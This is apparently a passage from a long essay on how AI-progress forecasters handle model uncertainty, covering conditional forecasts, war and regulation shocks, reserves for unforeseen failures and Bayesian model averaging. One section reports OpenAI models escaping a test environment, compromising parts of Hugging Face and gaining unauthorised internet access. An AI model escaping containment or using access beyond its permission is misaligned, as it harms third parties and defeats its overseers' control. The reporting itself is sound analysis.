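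AI forecasts are open to the same feedback, which could make them more or less likely to come true. Investors who believe a forecast that full automation is near could increase their spending, as Davidson's model includes, and so help to bring it about. A government alarmed by the same forecast could instead restrict AI development, which would delay automation. Risk estimates can also change their own outcomes, since a company that takes a high estimate seriously may add safeguards that prevent the harm.

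AI forecasts probably affect what they predict more slowly than epidemic forecasts do. People can cancel a dinner the day they read a forecast, but companies take years to build chip factories, and laws often take as long to pass. A forecast of next year's AI time horizons should therefore have little effect on the outcome, while a forecast for 2035 could have a large one.

It will also be harder to measure. Epidemiologists could compare 50 states over several waves, but an Automated Coder will arrive at most once. If a government restricts computation and the milestone is late, forecasters can fairly say their assumption failed, but someone with a bad model could say the same. Forecasts of how much ability a given amount of computation produces would help distinguish good models from bad ones, because people could still check these forecasts under a restriction. The Lucas critique applies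 to them too, however.

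## Events that can be named: adding them or stating a condition

A forecaster may know that a war could cut off the supply of chips but use a model that doesn't include wars. The forecaster can then estimate the war's probability and effect and work out how much the forecast changes. Alternatively, the forecaster can make the forecast conditional on certain events not happening.

### Stating a condition

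Cotra chose to state a condition, noting that the 2020 report left out shocks from outside the field that might halt AI research. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has also used a condition, "as fast as is technically feasible", which it considers more informative than guessing how likely various degrees of slowdown are.

There is a good case for stating a condition. People who study AI progress have no special knowledge of what the Chinese leadership will do about Taiwan, and a conditional forecast lets readers get that probability from someone who does. It also suits a government deciding whether to slow AI down, which needs to know what will happen if it does nothing and has little use for a forecast that already includes a guess about its decision.

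In an interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), Cotra called the adjustment for out-of-model considerations considerable, but smaller than the uncertainty inside the model, where the computation needed for transformative AI spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. Effective compute growing 2.5-fold a year takes 55 years to cover that range, so a four-year interruption would be small by comparison. But METR's 80% range for one-month AI is only two years wide, half the length of that interruption. A comment on *Timelines to Transformative AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that social and political factors should account for more of the variance as the date gets closer.

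The main objection to stating a condition is that the excluded event may decide the outcome. One reader told Cotra that if regulation delayed AI by 20 years, every conditional timeline would look bad in hindsight, but accepted that a conditional forecast isn't misleading if the forecaster states the condition up front. That seems fair to the forecaster, but people tend to repeat the date and drop the condition, as they did with IHME's assumption of a full lockdown.

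Compute-based models are especially open to this objection, because advanced chips come from a few very expensive factories that governments could easily control. The usual answer is that no country would hold back, because each would fear that a rival would develop advanced AI first. Bertrand Russell similarly argued that only a world government could restrain nuclear weapons, and events so far have not supported him.

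The condition matters more the more likely it is to fail. An event that only causes delay can lower the probability of reaching a milestone by a given date by at most the event's own probability. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 if nobody slows development down. A reader who thinks there is a 20% chance of a halt before then should put the overall probability between 40% and 60%. If the halt would always push the milestone past January 2030, and is equally likely whether progress is fast or slow, the probability is 48%. If the chance of a halt were only 2%, the reader could ignore the condition. A conditional forecast is therefore much more useful with even a rough probability that the condition will fail.

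### OpenAI's two pauses

Strictly speaking, the AI Futures Project's condition failed in the month the group adopted it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

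According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company paused training again from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* puts the second pause at 11 days.

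Together the pauses lasted about 25 days. Even if they had stopped all progress everywhere, they would have moved a forecast date by less than a month, and they stopped only part of the work at one company. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. The new safeguards may delay progress about as much as the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computation it covers (inference means running a model, not training it). If that overhead applied to all of a company's computation, it would set the company back about four weeks at the 10.7-fold yearly growth Epoch AI measured.

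These pauses are not a good reason to discard a conditional forecast, but they show that the condition needs a threshold, such as no halt of more than three months at the leading company. Without one, a forecaster whose date passes without the predicted event could claim that any short pause had broken the condition.

The cause of the first pause matters more than its length. OpenAI attributed it to the Hugging Face incident, rapid progress in its own research, and early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. A pause with these causes is more likely when AI advances fast. Forecasters also have almost no record for estimating how often such pauses happen, since Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says this may be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model over cyber concerns.

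### Adding a war over Taiwan

Some forecasters add such events informally. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* changes the weights on Cotra's anchors to allow for wars, pandemics, economic disruption and unknown unknowns, which lengthens the timeline. Readers can't tell how much of the adjustment is due to war, so they can't revise that part when the odds of war change.

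*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on a forum for AI researchers and forecasters, accepts that a model may leave out external shocks, but asks forecasters to flag the omission clearly and estimate how likely the larger shocks are. Most AI forecasts that mention a conflict over Taiwan assume it would be about AI. In the *AI 2027* scenario, for example, China considers an invasion or blockade only because the US has more computing power. The post argues that China might act for older reasons, before either government takes advanced AI seriously.

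When the author wrote, bettors on the prediction market Manifold gave about a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The author thought 22% was a bit high and had bet against it. These markets probably don't count a blockade, which could also cut off the supply of chips.

Kokotajlo objected that the post misrepresented the AI Futures Project by saying its forecasters now expected AI to take off in the 2030s, and the author changed this to "some of the forecasters". The correction affects the argument because a war can delay a milestone only if it starts before the milestone is reached. Kokotajlo's estimates from August 2026 imply an Automated Coder in spring 2028, which leaves less than a year and a half for a war to start first. Someone who expects the milestone in 2035 has to allow for several more years in which a war could start.

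Estimates of the damage vary even more than the odds. The post cites a report that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. It also cites a prediction that world output of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. One commenter expects a smaller slowdown than in the older estimates, because TSMC's factory in Arizona is now running.

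A forecaster who treats a 20-month interruption in chip supply as a 20-month delay to AI will probably overstate its effect. Companies would keep the chips they had, and researchers could go on improving algorithms. At the growth rates Epoch AI measured, if the amount of computation stayed constant for 20 months while algorithms kept improving, effective compute would still grow by as much as it normally does in about nine months, so the delay would be about 11 months. The delay would be closer to 20 months if researchers needed new chips for their experiments, and could be shorter than 11 if companies moved existing chips from serving customers to training.

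A war might also persuade governments to treat AI as a weapon. The post's author expects this would lead to secret crash programmes and attacks on data centres, and leave little room for safety research.

### A worked example

Suppose a model gives a 10% chance that a milestone arrives by the end of 2027 and a 60% chance that it arrives by the end of 2031. A forecaster thinks there is a 15% chance that something interrupts the chip supply in January 2028 and delays the milestone by four years if it hasn't already arrived.

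If there is no interruption, the chance of arrival by the end of 2031 is still 60%. If there is one, arrivals that the model puts between 2028 and 2031 move to between 2032 and 2035. Only the 10% from before the interruption still count, so the adjusted probability is

0.85 × 60% + 0.15 × 10% = 52.5%

The effect is smaller for later dates. If the model gives 80% by the end of 2035, the adjusted figure is 0.85 × 80% + 0.15 × 60%, or 77%. The same interruption lowers the forecast by 7.5 percentage points for 2031 but only three for 2035, because many of the delayed arrivals have happened by then.

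This calculation treats the interruption as equally likely however fast AI advances. OpenAI's first pause suggests that this is wrong for voluntary halts. It may also be wrong for wars, since a government might attack because it fears a rival's lead. To see how much this matters, suppose the model's figures are the average of two equally likely cases. If progress is fast, the milestone has a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 90% chance by the end of 2031. If progress is slow, the chances by those dates are zero and 30%.

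| Chance of interruption if progress is fast | If progress is slow | Overall | Milestone by end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| 15% | 15% | 15% | 52.5% |
| 25% | 5% | 15% | 50.5% |
| 45% | 15% | 30% | 42% |

Concentrating the same 15% risk in the fast case lowers the forecast by only two more points. The large drop in the last row comes mostly from a higher overall risk, because in that row fast progress adds new risk. A forecaster who takes the 15% from an estimate that doesn't account for AI, such as a historian's estimate of how often great powers go to war, may be missing that added risk.

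The dependence also changes what a conditional forecast means. If the risk of interruption is 25% in the fast case and 5% in the slow one, someone who learns only that no interruption happened should lower the probability of arrival by 2031 from 60% to about 56%, because the lack of interruption is mild evidence that progress was slow. The probability is still 60% if we suppose that nothing could interrupt progress, which is probably what the AI Futures Project means by "as fast as is technically feasible". But anyone who scores such forecasts only in the cases where no interruption happened will find them slightly too high, even if the model is perfect.

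### Multiplying in several derailments

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put several named events directly into their estimate. They wrote it for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, and by transformative AGI they meant AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, deployed at scale. They multiplied ten probabilities. The first five cover algorithms, fast learning, running costs below $25 an hour, robots, and the production of chips and power. The other five are the chances of avoiding derailment:

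| Possible derailment | Chance of avoiding it |
|---|---|
| Human regulation | 70% |
| Delay caused by AI itself, for instance by warning people to slow down | 90% |
| War, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 70% |
| Pandemics | 90% |
| Severe depressions | 95% |

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" assumes that a depression happens once every 200 years, which gives about a 10% chance of one in 20 years, and that half of these would delay AGI past 2043. It sets the risks from regulation and war higher than it would if AGI were not in prospect, because it expects governments to react as AGI approaches. Its probabilities of avoiding each of five kinds of derailment multiply to 38%, and all ten probabilities in the forecast multiply to 0.4%.

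In the discussion that followed, one critic suspected double counting. The critic saw the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War as one causal chain, and so would have put all delays into a single category. The critic also thought that a war might speed up an AI race instead of derailing it. The reply was that the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century look fairly independent, and that each probability already assumed that the other derailments had not occurred. If so, multiplying the probabilities is valid even if the events are linked. A single category would also be harder to estimate, because a forecaster would still need to start from the separate rates of wars, pandemics and depressions.

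This dispute has little effect on the result, because the estimate is low almost entirely due to the five technical factors. The derailments would overlap as much as possible if wars and regulation always came together, and pandemics, depressions and the rest struck only in futures that a war or regulation would have derailed anyway. The chance of avoiding all of them would then be 70% instead of 38%, and the final estimate would rise from 0.4% to 0.7%. Removing the derailments altogether would raise it only to 1.1%.

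One critic of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast, which multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps, argued that success in one area can make up for failure in another. Very efficient algorithms, for example, would reduce the need for cheap computing and new chip factories. The critic compared the method to estimating the chance that a sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring every one of them to be above average, which gives 1 in 32 instead of the correct 1 in 2. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had expected this kind of complaint, and say they made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and chose steps general enough to cover different routes to AGI. Conditioning accounts for the dependence between steps, but it doesn't help if AGI could arrive without one of them. A forecaster who doubts that transformative AI needs cheap robots, for instance, should drop that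 factor, which raises the estimate by two-thirds.

Their 38% also depends on their 2043 deadline. They think AGI is much more likely to arrive after 2043 than before, so if it does arrive in time, it will probably be close to the deadline, and a delay of a few years would be enough to miss it. If AGI would otherwise be ready in 2030, a war would have to delay it by 13 years to miss the deadline. A forecaster who expects AGI earlier and borrows the 38% would therefore greatly overstate the effect of wars and depressions. Giving each event its own date and length of delay, as in the worked example, avoids this mistake.

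## Reserving probability for what nobody has listed

A forecaster can add a war or a legal halt to a forecast because someone has thought of it. The forecaster accounts for hidden mistakes and unimagined events by reserving some probability for the model failing, and decides separately what to expect if it does.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what to believe after reading a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Either the argument is sound when the catastrophe happens or it isn't, so

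P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

By the definition of conditional probability, this becomes

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X given A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose a reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

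Ord and colleagues start with retraction rates to estimate how often arguments are flawed. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about six papers in every 100,000. A statistical model estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Even that range probably understates how often arguments are flawed, since journals retract papers only for serious errors that someone has noticed. The best data on arithmetic slips came from hospitals, where staff get the dose wrong 1% to 2% of the time.

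They also split soundness into parts, so that

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because the theory of his time did not include heating by radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb understood the theory but left a reaction out of their model, and the bomb exploded with 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The first *AI 2027* model had both a modeling error (a wrong assumption about software progress) and a software bug.

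Their main example is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would destroy the Earth. The safety case for an earlier American accelerator included a calculation of about 30 steps that put the risk from one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk.

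The earlier safety case turned out to have a flaw. It relied on the Earth having survived similar collisions, which cosmic rays cause all the time. But nobody could observe the Earth having been destroyed, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. The accelerator had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

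The LHC's own safety analysis was stronger because it used several arguments, each of which would still hold if the previous one failed. Physicists expect tiny black holes to evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would have revealed any danger. If they could also lose their charge, any kind that could consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars long ago.

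Ord and colleagues still thought this wasn't enough. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people. If society accepts at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the probability of disaster must be below 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they knew of no argument for a figure that low.

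According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published a probability for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but one of them mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. That figure may fairly summarize what the physics implies, but it can't be anyone's overall probability of disaster, because the chance of a mistake in the physics is vastly larger.

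### A worked AI example

Suppose an AI company's safety assessment puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%. A reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that the assessment has a serious flaw, and that the risk would be 10% if it did. The overall risk is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.095% + 0.5%

or about 0.6%. The possibility of a flaw accounts for 84% of this. If the company halved the calculated risk, the total would fall by less than a tenth. If outside checks halved the chance of a flaw, it would fall by about two-fifths.

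The same doubts hardly affect a larger estimate. Carlsmith's 5.1% risk of an AI takeover would rise only to 5.3%.

Both of the reviewer's numbers are hard to estimate. Retraction rates come mostly from biomedical papers, and nobody has checked enough AI safety assessments against outcomes to produce an equivalent. The reviewer also has to define a flaw. Under a loose definition that counts any error, nearly every assessment is flawed, but most errors are harmless, so the risk given a flaw is close to the calculated 0.1%. A strict definition that counts only errors that overturn the conclusion makes flaws rarer and the risk given a flaw higher. Combining the flaw rate from the loose definition with the risk from the strict one makes the total too high.

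The risk given a flaw is the harder of the two to estimate because it depends on what the flaw is, and a reviewer who knew that would correct the assessment instead.

A second argument for safety helps to the extent that its flaws are independent of the first one's. If two arguments each have an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is only 0.25%. But one argument might be that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, and the other that it has no harmful goals. These arguments aren't independent if both rely on tests the model can recognise.

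### Why evidence can't settle the catch-all

Forecasters who compare several hypotheses have a similar problem with the catch-all hypothesis, which holds that something not on their list is true. Ord's row for unforeseen risks is an example. Bayes' rule raises or lowers the probability of a hypothesis according to how well it predicted the evidence, but the catch-all predicts nothing definite because nobody knows what the missing hypothesis is.

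The philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn give the example of a food inspector who tests five restaurant dishes for salmonella. In a clean kitchen each dish has a 1% chance of infection, and in a careless one 20%. All five tests are positive, which has a probability of one in ten billion if the kitchen is clean and about three in 10,000 if it is careless. An inspector who considers only these two hypotheses has to conclude that the kitchen is almost certainly careless. A sensible inspector would also wonder whether there is another explanation.

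Suppose the inspector had given "something else" a 5% probability beforehand and divided the rest equally between the two kinds of kitchen. The new probability depends on how likely five positives are if something else is going on. If that likelihood is one in 32, as it would be if all sequences of results were equally likely, the probability of "something else" rises from 5% to 91%. If it is one in 10,000, the probability falls to about 3%. The inspector has no basis for choosing between these two likelihoods.

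This changes once the inspector thinks of a specific alternative, such as contaminated test strips that make every test positive. If contaminated strips and a careless kitchen were equally likely before the tests, contaminated strips are now 3,125 times as likely. A result that is improbable under every listed hypothesis is therefore a good reason to look for new ones, even though it doesn't give the catch-all a probability.

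In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested assigning no probability to the catch-all. Wenmackers and Romeijn developed this idea into open-minded Bayesianism. Most of the time, their forecaster states every probability on the condition that one of the listed hypotheses is true. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, the forecaster separates it from the catch-all, gives it the probability it should have had at the start, and updates that probability on the evidence already seen. The forecaster can always say how much more probable one listed hypothesis is than another, but not how probable either is overall.

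Their method loses the standard guarantee that a Bayesian's predictions will eventually match those of the true hypothesis, as *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves. The paper also offers a revised method that keeps a version of the guarantee.

Governments have to make decisions whether or not a forecaster's list is complete. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk with the warnings before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, argues that people who have to choose must work with rough and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. If a forecaster declines to give a probability for developments outside the list, readers will probably treat it as zero.

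### Discovering new possibilities

Economists use "unawareness" to mean being unable to conceive of a possibility, rather than not knowing whether it will happen. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, give the example of Columbus, who presumably considered sinking, turning back and reaching India, but couldn't have listed the discovery of an unknown continent.

Ordinary Bayesian learning rules possibilities out, but discovering an unlisted possibility adds one. Karni and Vierø derive a rule for that case, which reduces the probability of each old possibility by the same proportion. Suppose a forecaster attributes a slowdown in AI benchmark scores to a shortage of chips (50%), a shortage of data (30%) or regulation (20%). Someone then points out that companies may be keeping their best systems private. If the forecaster gives this explanation 10%, the others fall to 45%, 27% and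 18%. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new explanation should get.

Keeping the ratios fixed makes sense if the forecaster has learned only that the new explanation is possible. But the discovery often comes with other evidence. If the forecaster heard about the private systems from a leaked document showing that the company had plenty of chips, the chip explanation should lose a larger share of its probability than the others. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) generalises the rule to cover discovery and ordinary evidence together.

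A forecaster who already has a reserve for unlisted explanations can take the 10% from it and leave the probabilities of the listed ones unchanged. After a few discoveries, the reserve will be almost empty. That is sometimes right, because each discovery can leave fewer to make, as it did for explorers mapping coasts. But AI companies keep changing how they build and use their systems, which creates new ways for a forecast to fail, so a forecaster who keeps discovering omissions should probably refill the reserve.

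The probability of a newly discovered possibility is also especially uncertain. *Learning under unawareness* represents this uncertainty with a lower and an upper probability, which move closer together as evidence comes in. For the private systems, the forecaster might start with a range of 5% to 20%.

Grant and Quiggin (2012) give the most general reason for having a reserve in *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness*. They show that in standard formal models, people can't deduce that they are unaware of something. People can still infer it from experience, because they have been surprised before and have seen others overlook things. An AI forecaster who has never found a serious omission in their own model can still learn from the AI Futures Project, which found one in its model, and from METR, which found one in Anthropic's report.

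### Setting the size of the reserve

Track records are the best place to start. Suppose that forecasters of some kind publish 95% ranges, but only a share h of the outcomes fall inside them. Sound models miss 5% of the time anyway. If flawed models miss a share m of the time, and a share r of the models are flawed, then

1 − h = 0.05 × (1 − r) + m × r

which gives

r = (0.95 − h) / (m − 0.05)

In the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, h was about 79% for the combined projections, so r is 17% if flawed projections always miss and 36% if they miss only half the time. For the typical single model, h was about 41%, so r is at least 57%. These figures exclude the weeks after an unanticipated variant took over, so a forecast meant to cover those weeks too would need a larger reserve.

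Nobody knows how far these rates carry over from epidemics to AI progress, but they make it hard to defend a reserve of only 1% or 2% for a forecast that depends on a single model and extends several years ahead.

Failure rates include failures from every cause. If a forecaster adds a war over Taiwan to the model and then sets the reserve equal to the full failure rate, any past failures caused by war count twice. The forecaster needs to know what share of failures had causes that the model doesn't include.

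Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, analyses rules that can help with this. Statisticians developed them to estimate the chance that the next animal a biologist catches belongs to a new species. After T observations of k different kinds, the chance that the next one is of a new kind is

(θ + α × k) / (T + θ)

θ sets how strongly the forecaster initially expects novelty, and α, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much past novelty increases that expectation. In Augustus De Morgan's nineteenth-century version, θ is 1 and α is 0, so after 20 observations the chance that the next is of a new kind is one in 21, or about 5%. The chance is the same whether the 20 were all alike or all different, which seems wrong here. If α is 0.5, the chance is 10% when the 20 observations include two kinds and 33% when they include 12.

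Suppose a forecaster collects 20 failed forecasts, finds 12 different causes, and estimates that 30% of such forecasts fail. With α at 0.5, the reserve for unlisted causes is 33% of that 30%, or about 10%. The forecaster still has to choose θ and α by judgement. The rules also assume that the order of the observations doesn't matter, which is doubtful if new causes of failure are becoming more common.

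AI forecasters' own adjustments to their models also imply reserves, but those are judgements, not records of how often forecasts fail.

### What to expect if the model fails

The reserve needs its own probability distribution. Cotra's 10% reserve covered only the possibility that the biological anchors were too low, so it could move the forecast later but not earlier.

A fallback distribution should depend as little as possible on the model that may have failed. One simple choice is a constant chance each year. In this example, the forecaster gives the model 85% and reserves 15% for a fallback in which the milestone has a 5% chance of arriving in each year from 2027:

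| Milestone by the end of | Model | Fallback | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1% | 5% | 1.6% |
| 2031 | 60% | 23% | 54% |
| 2050 | 97% | 71% | 93% |

The reserve moves the 2031 figure by only six points, but it more than doubles the chance that the milestone hasn't arrived by 2050, from 3% to 7%. Results for distant dates depend heavily on the fallback. As the fallback's yearly chance rises from 2% to 10%, the combined figure for 2031 rises only from 52% to 57%, while the chance of no arrival by 2050 falls from 12% to 4%. A forecaster who mainly wants a median needn't worry much about the fallback, but someone planning for extreme cases should try several.

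Sometimes doubt about a model shouldn't change the forecast. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of Bob, who has bought a lottery ticket. The lottery may be rigged, in which case the usual calculation of his chances is wrong. But there is no more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else, so his chance of winning stays the same. Doubt changes a forecast only if the forecaster would expect something different without the model.

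### Whether the reserved probabilities have any support

The clearest dispute about this concerns the value of preventing human extinction. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that this value is much lower than many people think unless extinction risk is high now but will soon become very low and stay there (the "time of perils" hypothesis). Otherwise, preventing one catastrophe would gain humanity only a short time before the next. Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis is probably false.

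Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues that thinking a high-stakes hypothesis is probably false isn't enough to dismiss it. Suppose preventing extinction is worth a million units if the hypothesis is true and one unit if it isn't. With only 1% credence in the hypothesis, the expected value is still about 10,000 units. Chappell cites Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg and applies their reasoning to value. Someone who is 99% confident in a model with low stakes still has to consider what the other 1% contains.

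Thorstad replied in December 2025 that this assigns a non-trivial probability to a strong claim without new evidence for it. Anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes, including ones that support the opposite conclusion, such as a future dictator who tortures everyone. Most detailed claims about the far future must have tiny probabilities, because so many of them are mutually exclusive. The time of perils hypothesis combines several such claims, including that the risk will fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude and stay low for a million years or more. Thorstad adds that repeating this move quickly makes an argument improbable. If an argument needs three claims, each with a 1% probability given the others, it has a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

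Chappell had already acknowledged that opposite scenarios could cancel out, and that people may give a claim a vanishingly small probability if they think it deserves one. In reply to Thorstad, he said the 1% was only an illustration. His point was that nobody can establish low expected stakes from a single best-guess model. He also denied that someone who finds the hypothesis credible has any special burden of proof.

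Chappell's arithmetic is correct, but it takes the 1% as given, and Thorstad is right to ask where that figure comes from. Thorstad's own probabilities for Carlsmith's premises gave a 0.00002% risk of an AI takeover. If that calculation has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and the risk would be 5% in that case, the total is at least 0.05%, or 2,500 times his original figure. The 1% seems modest given how often arguments fail. The 5% needs a separate argument, and people who disagree about AI risk will probably disagree about that too.

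Thorstad's point about tiny probabilities has less force against a reserve for unlisted events as a whole. A thousand mutually exclusive scenarios, each with a probability of 0.01%, add up to 10%. But most forecast failures aren't catastrophes, so a 10% chance that a model omits something important doesn't imply a 10% chance of disaster.

In *Unknown unknowns*, Crease (2016) objects more bluntly that people who appeal to unknown unknowns to get particle colliders closed are doing science a disservice. Taken far enough, such appeals would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that when an action has no plausible way of causing a disaster, not doing it seems just as likely to cause one, so the two possibilities cancel. This reply works for dropping a pencil but is harder to apply to advanced AI, because researchers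 have described in some detail how AI could cause a catastrophe.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that worries about tiny probabilities hardly apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. This is a reply to people who accept those probabilities, but it doesn't answer Thorstad because he does not accept them.

### Doubt mistaken for reassurance

Many of Cotra's critics made a different mistake, which *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. They noticed that the model could be wrong and concluded that there was nothing to worry about. In the formula, this means assuming that powerful AI had no chance of arriving soon if the model was flawed.

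The model gives a 60% chance of a milestone by the end of 2031. Someone who thinks the model is as likely as not to be flawed should still give at least 30%, or 41% with the 5%-a-year fallback. To give a probability close to zero, they would have to be nearly sure both that the model is wrong and that the milestone is far away. Cotra's critics were right that the forecast could be wrong, but they had found no reason to rule out that its predicted date was too late.

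Doubt about the argument behind a risk estimate raises very low estimates, because almost any fallback estimate is higher, but it should usually lower very high ones. It can therefore be a mistake to treat doubt as a reason to worry more. If the argument behind Soares's 77% risk of an AI takeover has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 10% in that case, the overall risk is about 64%.

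## Averaging several models

Forecasters who have several models of the same thing usually respond to model uncertainty by averaging the models' forecasts. In the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, the combined forecast had a lower error than any single team's. Whether averaging also helps when every model is wrong depends on how the forecaster sets the weights and on whether the models share their mistakes.

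### Bayesian model averaging

The standard statistical method weights each model by the probability, given the data, that it is true. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, write it as

p(Δ | y) = Σ p(Δ | Mₖ, y) × p(Mₖ | y)

Here Δ is the quantity to forecast, y is the data so far, and the sum runs over all the models, M₁, M₂ and so on. The term p(Δ | Mₖ, y) is the forecast that model k gives once the modeller has fitted it to the data. The term p(Mₖ | y) is the model's weight, which comes from Bayes' rule:

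p(Mₖ | y) = p(y | Mₖ) × p(Mₖ) / Σ p(y | Mⱼ) × p(Mⱼ)

p(Mₖ) is the probability the forecaster gave the model before seeing the data. p(y | Mₖ), the marginal likelihood, is the probability of the data under the model, averaged over all the parameter values the modeller thought possible. Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 100%.

Suppose two models start with equal weights, and the data were three times as probable under the first as under the second. The weights become 75% and 25%. If an event has a 60% chance under the first model and a 20% chance under the second, the weighted average is 50%.

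Averaging over parameter values makes a model's weight depend heavily on the range of values allowed. Suppose a parameter is probably between −1 and 1, and the modeller allows for values of around 10 in either direction. Allowing for values of around 1,000 instead hardly changes the forecasts, but it spreads the probability over many values that fit badly, so the model's weight falls roughly a hundredfold. A modeller who widens the ranges out of caution can therefore accidentally remove a model from the average. In one of Yao and colleagues' simulations, where one of the 15 candidate models was true, nearly every other method converged on that model given enough data, but Bayesian model averaging did not because of the ranges assumed for the parameters.

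### When no model on the list is true

The statisticians Bernardo and Smith classified problems by whether the true model is among the candidates. In the M-closed case it is, but nobody knows which one it is, so the problem involves only model uncertainty. In the M-open case, the true model is not among the candidates and nobody can write it down, so the problem involves misspecification. In an intermediate case, forecasters could write down the true model but use simpler ones for convenience.

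Bayesian model averaging suits the M-closed case, where one of the candidate models is true. Its formula has no term for "none of these", so the weights add up to 100% even if every model is wrong. As data accumulate, nearly all the weight goes to the model closest to the truth, even if that model is still far from it.

Yao and colleagues show this with data drawn from a bell curve centred on 3.4. The candidate models are eight bell curves of the same width, centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8, so all of them are wrong. A common way to compare such models is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to what happened. The curve centred on 3 scores an average of 0.1 higher per observation than the curve centred on 4, which means it typically gives each outcome about 10% more probability.

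Over 50 observations, that small advantage adds up to a difference of about 5 in log score, so the data are e⁵, or 148, times as probable under the better curve. If the two curves start with equal weights, they end up with 99.3% and 0.7%. After 100 observations, the better curve has more than 99.99%. The forecaster now has a single forecast centred on 3, and nothing in the calculation shows that the truth lies between the two curves.

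The same thing happens with real data. *Prediction with Misspecified Models* (Geweke and Amisano) compared three models of the US economy on quarterly forecasts from 1966 to 2010. By the early 1970s, Bayesian model averaging had given essentially all the weight to one of them.

*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) raises this problem for a new technique in which a language model writes the candidate models. The language model can quickly produce a long list, but there is no reason to expect the list to include the true model, and the weight can still concentrate on one wrong candidate.

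### Weights chosen for accurate forecasts

A forecaster can give up on finding the true model and choose the weights that would have produced the best combined forecasts. In stacking, these are the weights w₁, w₂ and so on that maximise the average, over all observations i, of

log Σ wₖ × p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ)

The weights must be non-negative and add up to one. The term y₋ᵢ means all the data except observation i, so each model forecasts each observation using only the others. This stops a model from getting a higher weight by memorising the data.

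*Optimal Prediction Pools* (Geweke and Amisano, 2009) does nearly the same for data that arrive in order. Each model forecasts the next value from earlier ones, and the forecaster chooses the weights that would have given the combined forecast the best log score so far. Geweke and Amisano call this weighted combination a prediction pool.

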